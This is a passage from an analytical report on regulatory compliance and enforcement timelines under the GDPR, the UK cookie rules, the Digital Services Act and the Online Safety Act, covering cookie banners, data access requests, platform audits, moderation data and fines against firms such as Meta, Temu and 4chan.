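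Such designs do steer people's choices. In an experiment with 521 people who did not know the banner was being studied, Berens and colleagues found that showing the reject option as a text link instead of a button had the largest effect. The 2024 manual count found that 38 percent of the banners that otherwise complied had a noticeably more eye-catching accept button. Some publishers avoided offering a free reject button by asking visitors to accept tracking or pay. These paywalls appeared on 6.3 percent of the European sites, compared with 0.7 percent in the first study of them. Most regulators allow them if the price is fair.

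### Guidance, cases and the French fines

Compliance varied widely by country, which suggests what influenced it. Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found a correlation of 0.62 between how common reject buttons were and whether the national regulator had published guidance on cookie banners, and a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cookie cases. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) In September 2024, the share of banners with a reject option averaged 38 percent in the 12 countries with dated guidance and 24 percent in the ten with none.

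These figures do not establish that guidance matters more than enforcement. With only 23 countries, the standard 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance and from 0.01 to 0.71 for cases. The test also did not account for when the guidance appeared. Austria and Belgium published theirs only in 2023, so it cannot explain their earlier results. Slovakia had neither guidance nor recorded cases, but reached 43 percent. Denmark led with 61 percent and had 15 cases but no recorded fines. Countries where people care more about privacy may have both busier regulators and more careful websites.

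France is a better test because its regulator, the CNIL, took each step on a known date. The CNIL published its guidance on 1 October 2020 and gave websites until 31 March 2021 to adapt, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). Dimova and colleagues found no jump in the use of reject buttons after either date.

On 31 December 2021, 43 months after the GDPR began to apply, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It gave them three months to change their banners and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay, as DLA Piper's *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants* (2022) reports. Compliance among French sites rose by about 16 percent by March 2022, and by a further 22 percent by September, after Google announced in April that it would redesign its banner across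 the EU.

The timing strongly suggests that the fines influenced other websites, but the sample is small. Only 81 French sites had a banner throughout the study, so a change at one site moves the national rate by more than a percentage point. A CNIL employee co-wrote the study.

In France, orders to individual organisations worked before the fines did. In July 2021 the CNIL ordered about forty organisations with busy websites to make refusing cookies easier by 6 September. CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* reports that 30 had complied by around that date, four had asked for more time and four had not replied. Most of them thus complied within about seven weeks of being ordered to, after nine months of general guidance had not produced this result. The CNIL had already fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020, as DW's *France fines Google, Facebook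 over cookies* (2022) notes, so firms had reason to take its orders seriously. But forty websites are too few to show up in a random sample of the country's websites.

Among the 1,000 most popular sites in France, the share that stored more than six cookies from outside companies before a visitor had made any choice fell from 24 percent in January 2021 to 12 percent in August 2022, according to the CNIL's monitoring. Guidance, orders and fines all came during or just before this period, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The problem persisted, and in September 2025 the CNIL fined Google again over cookies, along with the clothing retailer Shein (CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices*).

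### The OneTrust complaints

Private complaints put pressure on websites too. In spring 2021 the privacy group noyb scanned thousands of sites that used consent banners from OneTrust, a large supplier. On 31 May it sent draft complaints to the operators of 516 sites and gave them a month to fix the violations. Firms fixed 42 percent of the violations, according to noyb (2021), though Dimova and colleagues give that figure as the share of sites that fixed theirs. Only 18 percent of the companies fixed everything, and noyb filed formal complaints against the other 422.

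Of the companies that used pre-ticked boxes, 68 percent removed them, and of those with no reject option, 42 percent added one. Only 18 percent of those that lacked an easy way to withdraw consent introduced one. Some firms told noyb that they feared losing out to rivals that did not comply, or that they wanted a clear ruling first. German companies dismissed French guidance as applying only in France. Amazon, Google, Facebook and other large sites with their own banners, which noyb had reviewed separately, all refused to settle.

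Compliance was lower in a second round in 2022. Firms had 60 days instead of 30 but fixed only 24 percent of violations, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*. The group called the remaining sites "hopeless cases". Early results are generally hard to extrapolate from because the firms most willing to comply do so first.

In October 2022 noyb repeated its original scan and could compare 1,631 sites. Of the 1,148 it had never contacted, 543 had improved their banners, but only 78 fully complied. noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022) attributes the improvements to the deterrent effect of its complaints. Some of the sites may instead have reacted to the French fines, and OneTrust had also changed its standard settings in the meantime. noyb could not separate these causes because it had no comparison group of sites unaffected by any of them.

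Dimova and colleagues doubt that banner suppliers did much to spread reject buttons. The buttons also spread on sites that built their own banners, and no major supplier's customers ever added them all at once. In 2024, 55 percent of banners from the supplier Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 49 percent for OneTrust and 27 percent for sites without a known supplier. These findings are good evidence that suppliers did not force their customers to comply, but they do not rule out that new default settings helped, since a site could keep its old design.

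### Letters to Britain's top 1,000 websites

The UK kept the GDPR's rules after it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has done the most to contact websites individually. In November 2023 it warned 53 of the country's top 100 sites about their advertising cookies and gave them a month to act (RPC's *ICO warns UK’s most visited websites to improve cookie choices*). The ICO (2024) reported that 38 had changed their banners by the end of January and four had promised to.

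The regulator then extended the campaign. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that it had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 sites, so about two thirds had apparently fallen short more than five years after the deadline. By December, 979 of the top 1,000 sites passed its checks. Of these, 415 had passed without intervention and 564 changed after the ICO contacted them (ICO, 2025). The ICO had to issue preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases. By April 2026, 992 sites were passing (ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026)).

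These are the highest compliance rates in any of the cookie studies, and they come from the regulator that ran the campaign. The checks covered whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor chose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site respected a refusal, so they come closer to measuring actual compliance than a search for a button does. But each site only had to pass on the day of its latest test, and the ICO warned that some might go back to their old practices.

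Another audit reached a very different result from the ICO's. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports that ALT Agency, a Birmingham web agency, tested 200 well-known sites in 2026 and found that 120 set tracking cookies before users consented. Web agencies like ALT can profit from concern about cookie breaches. ALT also counted cookies that measure how people use a site, whereas the ICO looked at advertising cookies, and the two used different lists of sites. Both results could be accurate, in which case many sites corrected only what the regulator was checking.

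The top 1,000 are also the sites a regulator is most likely to notice. The ICO has persuaded OneTrust and another supplier, Usercentrics, to offer templates that follow its guidance. These may help smaller sites, but the ICO has not published a compliance rate for those sites.

### Requests for personal data

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, normally within a month. A company's website doesn't show whether it complies, so researchers have to send requests and check the responses.

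For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann posed as ordinary users of 225 phone apps and sent the vendors subject access requests between 2015 and 2019. The vendors fulfilled between 15 and 53 percent of the requests, and the rate unexpectedly fell between the GDPR's start and the end of the study. About a fifth of vendors did not respond, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020). Kröger and colleagues expect poor results as long as vendors take requests by email and process them by hand.

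Other companies did somewhat better. In *Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, 21 of 38 tracking companies disclosed information on time. In *GDPR* (2020), researchers tried to obtain their data from 341 organisations, most of them popular websites, and could not get it from 36 percent. Among those that handled the request, 89 percent met the time limit, and the average response took 16 days. However, almost half of the organisations that handled the request did so in ways that could expose a user's data to someone else.

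Companies still did not fully comply after several more years. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared how major online services responded to requests for personal data in November 2018 and November 2023, and found that none met every requirement. That is a strict test, but these were large companies with five years' practice at answering requests that anyone could make.

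## Reports on time, results later: large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Privacy regulators had to oversee an enormous number of websites, whereas the European Commission supervises only a few dozen services under the strictest part of the DSA. It has designated each one individually, so it would quickly notice a missing report. Nearly all of these services have produced the documents the law requires. The quality of those documents is much more doubtful, as is how much the platforms have changed besides publishing them.

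### What the platforms owed

The duties of the first 19 services began in late August 2023.

| Duty | What it involves | First due or published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A yearly analysis of dangers such as illegal content, and measures to reduce them | Due August 2023, public from November 2024 |
| Advertisement library | A searchable public archive of adverts | Due August 2023 |
| Moderation database | A record of each decision to restrict content, sent to the Commission | September 2023 |
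| Transparency reports | Totals for content moderation, twice a year | Due October 2023 |
| Independent audit | A yearly check by an outside firm | Due for publication by 28 November 2024 |
| Researchers' access to data | Public data, plus internal data for approved researchers | Public data due August 2023, detailed rules for internal data adopted in 2025 |

Outsiders therefore waited 15 months for the first audits. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services required to have an audit had published a report, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The other two, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, joined the list in mid-2024, so their deadlines may not have passed.

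In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine. The duties start four months after a service is notified, so they should apply to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, from about the end of 2026.

### What the auditors concluded

Each platform hires and pays its own auditor, who gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion on each duty. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, compared the first two rounds of audits. The table shows the share of opinions that were negative.

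| Duty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Giving users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Sending decisions to the moderation database | 26% | 14% |
| Publishing the required moderation statistics | 31% | 22% |
| Telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved expert organisations | 0% | 23% |

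Platforms' audit results hardly changed. Auditors gave negative overall opinions to 16 of 19 services in 2024 and 19 of 23 in 2025. One failed duty is normally enough for a negative opinion, so a test of full compliance like this hides most of a firm's progress, as it did with the banks' risk-data principles.

The figures for individual duties could instead exaggerate the progress, because KPMG's totals leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor examines 100 duties and finds ten breaches, for a negative share of 10 percent. The next year all ten breaches continue, but the auditor reaches no conclusion on five of them. The negative share falls to five out of 95, or about 5 percent.

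Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, then hired another firm, BDO. BDO reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, because it followed an industry guideline against judging them. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round.

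KPMG's counting method also affects the results. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 and the highest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Even a positive opinion may reveal little about a platform's conduct. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a stated remedy. For example, at least three auditors advised platforms to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* also criticises limited testing and auditors' reluctance to examine recommender systems, which choose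 the posts and videos each user sees. By the second round, auditors no longer gave any negative opinions on recommender systems, but it is hard to know how much of this change reflects better systems.

A Commission official was more positive, telling MLex that the auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*).

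### Advertisement libraries and researchers' data

Advertisement libraries seem to have improved, but it is unclear by how much. KPMG reports that the share of negative audit opinions on the duty to maintain one fell from about 63 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in 2025, but elsewhere it gives the 2024 figure as 22 percent. In 2025 only two of the audited services failed the basic requirement to have a library, though more still had trouble making the data easy to search and retrieve. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because its library lacked essential information and was hard to use.

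These are judgements by auditors and regulators. Independent researchers could test a library by placing adverts on the platform and counting how many appear in it with the correct buyer and targeting information. Without such a test, a positive opinion is weak evidence that the library is complete.

Auditors and researchers have reached very different conclusions about platforms' duty to provide access to data. KPMG found no negative opinions on this duty in the second round of audits, though it notes that auditors did little testing and Commission investigations were still open. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) describes independent investigations that documented widespread obstacles, and adds that some of the largest platforms had only recently set up a way to request data.

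None of these works reports what share of researchers' requests succeeded, so they cannot show whether the 2025 rules on internal data have helped. A useful comparison would have to count unanswered requests as well as refused ones. It would also have to treat public and internal data separately, since researchers could request public data two years before the detailed rules for internal data existed.

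### The moderation database after two years

The moderation database allows a more direct test, because platforms report much of their moderation activity twice. They send the Commission a record of each decision, then publish totals in their transparency reports. If both are accurate and use the same definitions, the numbers should match.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million records from eight social media platforms. The table covers the largest category, action that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their own rules.

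| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
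| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported totals fairly close to the number of actions they had entered in the database. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many as it had entered. The comparison does not establish which number is right, and some of the gaps may come from different ways of counting. But a regulator or researcher who relied on the database alone would have missed almost all the moderation YouTube reported for ordinary videos and comments.

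Platforms must also submit records "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually did so on the day of the decision, while the median delay was about 18 days at TikTok and 31 days at X. X sent no records on 52 days of the half-year.

Several of these problems date back to the database's launch. The 2023 study analysed 353 million records from the first 100 days and found that a large fraction of the data was inconsistent and that X's data was the worst. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. This contradiction remained in late 2025. X has only ever sent records about illegal content, so the database omits everything X removes under its own rules.

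In July 2025 the Commission introduced compulsory templates for transparency reports. The templates let computers compare the reports with the database for the first time, but platforms made simple mistakes in filling them in. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template asked for its user numbers, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for automated moderation in all 24 official EU languages.

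Negative opinions on the database duty had nearly halved in the second round of audits, which mostly covers the period before these records. Auditors checked whether platforms had controls over what they sent, while the researchers examined the records themselves. A platform could therefore improve its procedures, earn a better opinion and still send data that contradicts its own report.

The European Commission discussed the inconsistencies with platforms on 2 December 2026. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the participants promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible.

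The law's rules on appeals have had more visible results than its rules on reporting, because a successful appeal changes what happens to a user's post or account. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Some platforms already accepted appeals before the DSA, so the law did not cause all of these reversals.

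### Four yearly risk reports and Meta's scam adverts

Risk assessments are meant to lead to changes in a platform's design. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the reports published in 2024 and 2025 to test whether the assessments had improved. It covers risks to elections and public debate on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X, with LinkedIn added in the second year. The groups asked whether each platform examined its own design as a source of harm, how broadly it understood public debate, whether outsiders could check that its measures worked, and how openly it described the staff and consultations involved.

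They found no substantive progress. Platforms still attributed most risks to "bad actors" who misused their services, and listed many countermeasures without the data needed to judge them. Meta's reports received the lowest of five ratings on whether outsiders could check how well the countermeasures worked. ECNL, another civil-society group, reviewed five platforms' reports from 2023 to 2025 in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) and similarly concluded that they give outsiders little meaningful insight.

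These groups campaign for stronger rules, and their benchmarks go beyond the wording of the law. For example, the DSA does not specifically require a platform to publish figures on the variety of political content in its users' feeds. A report could therefore score badly with Liberties and EPD and still be lawful.

Reports published in late 2026 show clearer changes on child safety. Most companies now compare their protections with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

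Meta reported the risk of scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram every year but, in the European Commission's provisional view, did not do enough about it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the DSA. Its investigation found that millions of scam adverts had produced billions of views in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk Meta had identified "remained largely unchanged" over its first four annual risk assessments.

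The Commission believes Meta's assessments involved too little study of known tactics, such as AI-generated adverts in which a public figure appears to recommend an investment. It also says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts posting these adverts in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The remedies it suggests include verifying who is behind an advert and exchanging warnings with banks.

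Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. In a statement reported in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the company said it had removed 159 million adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the previous year. It also said it verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect adverts that impersonate celebrities.

Meta's figures and the Commission's could all be correct. If scammers placed 165 million adverts and Meta removed 159 million, it would have caught 96 percent of them and left six million online. The number removed does not show how many people saw the adverts before Meta took them down. The Commission's announcement has no yearly figures for scam adverts, so "largely unchanged" may describe how Meta's reports presented the risk rather than a measured number of scams.

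The finding is provisional. If the Commission confirms it, Meta will have filed its risk assessments each year but still fallen short of compliance in practice 39 months after its duties began. Those 39 months would be a minimum estimate of Meta's time to comply, because the problem was still ongoing when the Commission issued its finding.

### Unclear duties or unwelcome ones

Platforms can reasonably argue that nobody had told them what a good risk assessment looked like. The law requires them to assess dangers to public debate, health and fundamental rights, but there were no settled standards for doing so. When national regulators and the Commission published their first joint overview of these risks, they stated that it was not guidance on how to comply. X cited uncertainty about the scope of the duties when it rejected FTI's recommendations. Deloitte, which also audits platforms, reports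 in *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that companies interpreted the law's terms in different ways.

The Commission also bears some of the blame for the poor moderation data. Researchers have long complained that platforms file too many decisions under vague catch-all categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that the database's categories overlap and fit some kinds of service better than others, so part of the problem may come from the database's design. On this reading, negative audit opinions fell because companies were learning a new system, and the 2026 reports on child safety show how quickly companies can respond once guidance exists.

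Researchers who have followed the reports are less convinced. Liberties and EPD describe the second round as a "consolidation" of existing practice rather than part of a learning process. Albert warns that audits could become another routine compliance product, because platforms largely set the standards that auditors use to judge them.

Some platforms failed to follow even precise instructions. The template made clear that platforms should report accuracy by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country and Pinterest did not report it at all. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Google complained in its transparency report that the Commission had not said precisely how to count users. But Google also wrote that a country's total should not generally exceed its residents and businesses combined, which would be about 26.5 million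 for the Netherlands, yet it reported 47 million monthly YouTube users there.

Such errors look more like carelessness than a strategy, since a company gains little from misfiling a number. Scam adverts are different because platforms earn money from advertising, and stricter checks could turn away some honest advertisers. That gives a platform a reason to delay the checks, though it does not prove that Meta did so.

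Pornhub's conduct suggests that clearer guidance does not always secure compliance. In its 2026 risk assessment, it again refused to check the age of every visitor in the EU, despite calls from EU officials. It argued that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had already introduced such checks in the UK, where the law explicitly requires them.

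## From deadline to fine: how long enforcement takes

By early November 2026, the EU had not fined Pornhub for refusing to check every visitor's age. The European Commission opened proceedings against the site in May 2025 and issued preliminary findings ten months later, but had not made a decision, according to its log of Digital Services Act cases. A firm in this position can usually carry on as before until the Commission decides, so the length of a case affects how much the firm gains by waiting.

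### Two cases, step by step

The Commission has fined Temu, an online marketplace, and Ofcom has fined 4chan, an American discussion board, for breaching main duties under the two online safety laws. The dates below come from the Commission's log and Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), except the date of the provisional notice to 4chan, which comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published confirmation decision against 4chan*.

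| Step | Temu, under the DSA | 4chan, under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request for information | 28 June 2024 | 14 April 2025 |
| Main duties begin | End of September 2024 | 17 March 2025 |
| Regulator opens a case | 31 October 2024 | 10 June 2025 |
| Preliminary finding on main duties | 28 July 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| Fine for breaching them | 28 May 2026, €200 million | 19 March 2026, £520,000 |
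| Next step towards compliance | Commission accepts Temu's plan, 26 October 2026 | Ofcom's deadline for 4chan to comply, 2 April 2026 |

Ofcom took half as long as the Commission overall, although both regulators took eight or nine months from opening the case to a preliminary finding. The Commission then took ten months to fine Temu, while Ofcom took five weeks to fine 4chan. 4chan had only ten working days to respond to the provisional notice. Under the DSA, a firm can examine the Commission's file before it replies, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators.

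Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 on 13 October 2025 for ignoring two requests for information, four months after opening the case. It could act that quickly because a missing reply is easy to prove. A regulator's first fine under a new law may therefore be for ignoring information requests, and anyone forecasting a first fine should say whether this kind counts.

Neither fine marks the date the firm's conduct changed. Temu's plan has five measures, including a risk analysis tailored to its marketplace and metrics to test whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so the first evidence of results should arrive in February 2027, about 28 months after the case opened.

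4chan had even less reason to hurry. Ofcom threatened it with further penalties totalling £800 a day if it missed the April deadline, but these would stop by 1 June and add at most £48,000. After that, 4chan would face no additional penalties for failing to comply unless Ofcom took a further step, such as asking a court to have the site blocked.

### Complaints from the GDPR's first day

Regulators issued small GDPR fines quickly. By the end of 2018, seven months after the law began to apply, they had fined a Portuguese hospital €400,000 and a German chat site €20,000.

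Cases against large firms varied much more in length. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the group filed its first complaints, against Google and Meta, on 25 May 2018, the day the law began to apply. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. Ireland's regulator announced fines on Meta totalling €390 million in January 2023, after 55 months. Both cases were about whether the company had a valid legal basis for showing people personalised adverts.

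Much of the difference came from the GDPR's rules on cross-border cases. The French regulator could act alone against Google because the company's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions. Meta's Irish office did take them, so the Irish regulator led that case and had to send its draft decision to regulators in other countries. They objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, had to settle the dispute.

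Irish cases can be slow even when they don't start with a complaint. In September 2021, the regulator opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of personal data to China, and it fined the company €530 million in April 2025, 43 months later. A much simpler dispute, over a complaint that YouTube had not given a user full access to their data, took even longer to decide, at about five and a half years, according to Notebookcheck (2025). By comparison, noyb notes that Austria's regulator is supposed to decide complaints within six months.

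### What Ireland's completed complaints show

Famous cases are a poor guide to how long an ordinary complaint takes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads most cases against large American technology companies, provides better evidence. It reported how many of the 1,293 valid cross-border complaints it had led since May 2018 were finished by 30 April 2023. The complaint ages in the table assume that complaints arrived evenly through each year.

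| Year received | Average age in April 2023 | Complaints | Concluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, from May | 56 months | 156 | 144 | 92% |
| 2019 | 46 months | 400 | 355 | 89% |
| 2020 | 34 months | 305 | 243 | 80% |
| 2021 | 22 months | 267 | 194 | 73% |
| 2022 | 10 months | 154 | 39 | 25% |

The last column, read from the bottom up, shows roughly how long complaints take to finish. About a quarter were finished after ten months and nearly three quarters after 22, so the halfway point was around 16 months. Progress then slowed, and 8 percent were still open after more than four and a half years. The figures combine different complaints from different years, so they would be misleading if the 2018 complaints were unusually easy or the regulator's staffing had changed a lot.

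Some of the early delay came from slow correspondence. The DPC writes to complainants abroad through their national regulator, which translates the letters, and one exchange can take three months or more. The DPC may contact a complainant three or four times while trying to settle a case, so these exchanges alone could take a year.

The larger problem is that a "concluded" complaint rarely led to a decision on whether the firm broke the law. Of the 975 finished complaints, 83 percent ended in an amicable settlement, and another 15 percent closed because the complainant stopped pursuing them. Suppose a user of Halden, the imaginary photo-sharing firm, complains that deleted photographs are still on its backup servers. Halden removes that user's copies, the user accepts, and the DPC closes the complaint. Other users' deleted photographs remain on the servers, and the DPC has not decided whether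 Halden broke the law.

In five years, the DPC sent other regulators only 13 draft decisions that arose from complaints. That is one for every 99 complaints it received, although a single decision can resolve several. The curve overstates how quickly disputed complaints are resolved, because it includes settlements and the easy complaints settle first. Of the 318 complaints still open, 22 percent were tied to a formal inquiry, and the DPC may pause a complaint until such an inquiry ends.

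The Data Protection Commission (DPC) defends settlement as a quicker and cheaper way to get people what they want, and complainants can refuse it. That is a good argument for someone who only wants a copy of their data. But when settlements count as completions, the completion curve measures how fast the regulator closes complaints, which is little help in predicting when a large firm will face a ruling. The pattern seems to have continued in 2025. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* counts 208 cross-border complaints concluded that year, up from 145 in 2024, and 163 amicable settlements that it notified to other regulators.

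### How few cases end in a fine

According to noyb, 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The total number of cases is very broad because it includes every complaint to a national regulator and every investigation that regulators started themselves. Some of those complaints would have been unfounded, and others were still open when the count ended. One fine can also resolve many complaints. If 100 people complain about the same practice and the regulator fines the company once, the rate is 1 percent even though the regulator has punished the only offender.

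The rate also doesn't reflect the size of fines. noyb found that Slovakia's regulator had the highest rate, at 6.84 percent, while France's was 0.10 percent. PPC Land, citing the European Data Protection Board's figures for 2025, reports that Slovakia's 542 fines came to about €469,000 and France's 84 fines to €487 million. The average fine was therefore about €870 in Slovakia and €5.8 million in France. A large company has much more to fear from the French regulator, despite its lower rate.

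Some regulators blame their budgets for the shortage of decisions, according to noyb, which counters that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 percent in four years without a significant increase in fines. Lack of money does constrain regulators elsewhere. Austria's regulator announced in September 2025 that it would sharply restrict its work because of budget cuts, according to noyb's annual report. Ireland's DPC also faces a growing caseload, with 45 percent more cases received in 2025 than the year before.

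### Appeals and a new time limit

Regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That total counts all fines imposed, whether or not they have been collected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04 billion of it, and passes a fine to the treasury only after a court has confirmed it. The privacy group noyb says its cases led to €2 billion in fines, many of which remain uncollected because of appeals.

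An appeal can add years to enforcement. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and the country's Administrative Court upheld the fine in March 2025. Amazon was then reportedly considering a further appeal. DLA Piper warns that firms have successfully appealed against fines in most of the countries it surveyed, so the total value of fines may shrink.

Besides fining a firm, regulators can set a deadline for it to change its conduct. The DPC's decision gave TikTok six months to bring its data processing into line with the law or suspend the transfers to China. Such an order may matter more to users than the fine, but this one came three and a half years after the inquiry began.

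A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead regulator 15 months to submit a draft decision in a cross-border case, and up to 12 months more if the case is complex. If these limits had applied to the TikTok inquiry, the draft would have been due by the end of 2023, even with the extension. The DPC issued its final decision in April 2025.

The limit covers only part of a case, because other regulators can still object to the draft and the firm can still appeal. noyb criticised the original proposal for its long deadlines and complicated procedures. It credits the European Parliament and member states with adding some rights for complainants, but thinks the final version may still cause more confusion than it removes. Regulators may also treat 15 months as the normal length of a case, even for simple complaints they could settle sooner.

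### Sixteen proceedings under the Digital Services Act

The Commission opened 16 formal proceedings between December 2023 and October 2026. The table counts a case against several services of one firm as one proceeding. Two of TikTok's proceedings share a row, as do both of Meta's, because some preliminary findings in the log are not linked to a specific proceeding. The log runs to 6 November 2026, and the table adds two later decisions on Meta.

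| Firm | Opened | Preliminary findings | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | Fined €120 million on 5 Dec 2025, action plan accepted 15 Jul 2026, other parts open |
| TikTok, two proceedings | 19 Feb and 17 Dec 2024 | 15 May and 24 Oct 2025, 6 Feb, 24 Jul and 6 Nov 2026 | Commitments accepted on one part 5 Dec 2025, rest open |
| AliExpress | 14 Mar 2024 | 18 Jun 2025 | Commitments accepted on some parts 18 Jun 2025, fined €550 million on 20 Jul 2026 |
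| TikTok Lite | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Ended by commitments 5 Aug 2024 |
| Meta, two proceedings | 30 Apr and 16 May 2024 | 24 Oct 2025, 29 Apr, 10 Jul and 3 Dec 2026 | Commitments accepted on one part 30 Nov 2026, rest open |
| Temu | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | Fined €200 million on 28 May 2026, action plan accepted 26 Oct 2026 |
| Pornhub, Stripchat and XNXX, one proceeding each | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | Open |
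| XVideos | 27 May 2025 | None listed | Open |
| X, over its chatbot Grok | 26 Jan 2026 | None listed | Open |
| Shein | 17 Feb 2026 | None listed | Open |
| Snapchat | 26 Mar 2026 | None listed | Open |
| Booking.com | 21 Oct 2026 | None listed | Open |

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission opened nine proceedings in 2024, while the table lists seven. The Commission probably counted Facebook and Instagram separately in both Meta cases.

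The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu, 24 months to fine X and 28 months to fine AliExpress, counting from the opening of each case. Counting from the start of each firm's duties, it took about 20, 27 and 35 months. These were the first cases to finish, so a typical case probably takes longer. Of the eight proceedings that the Commission opened before 2025, three have led to fines and one has ended with commitments. The other four, all against TikTok or Meta, are still at least partly open after about two years or more.

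The size of the fine does not seem to explain the delay. AliExpress received the largest fine, a record under the DSA when the Commission announced it, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*). But X's case took five months longer than Temu's and ended in a smaller fine.

A request for information from the Commission is a weak sign that it will open a case. The Commission sent public requests to 23 services and later opened proceedings against 12 of them. It opened a case against X about two months after first sending it a request, and against Booking.com after 33 months. It has sent five requests to YouTube and three to Amazon without opening a case against either.

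#### Cases that end in commitments

Commitments can end a case quickly when the firm can switch off the disputed feature. TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app, rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures. By 24 April, TikTok had announced that it would suspend the rewards. The Commission made the company's commitments binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

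Other commitments took nearly as long as a fine, or longer. TikTok's second set, in December 2025, came 21 months after the case opened. Meta agreed to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission made these commitments binding 31 months after it opened proceedings. Meta has four more months to carry them out, so the changes are due almost three years after the case opened.

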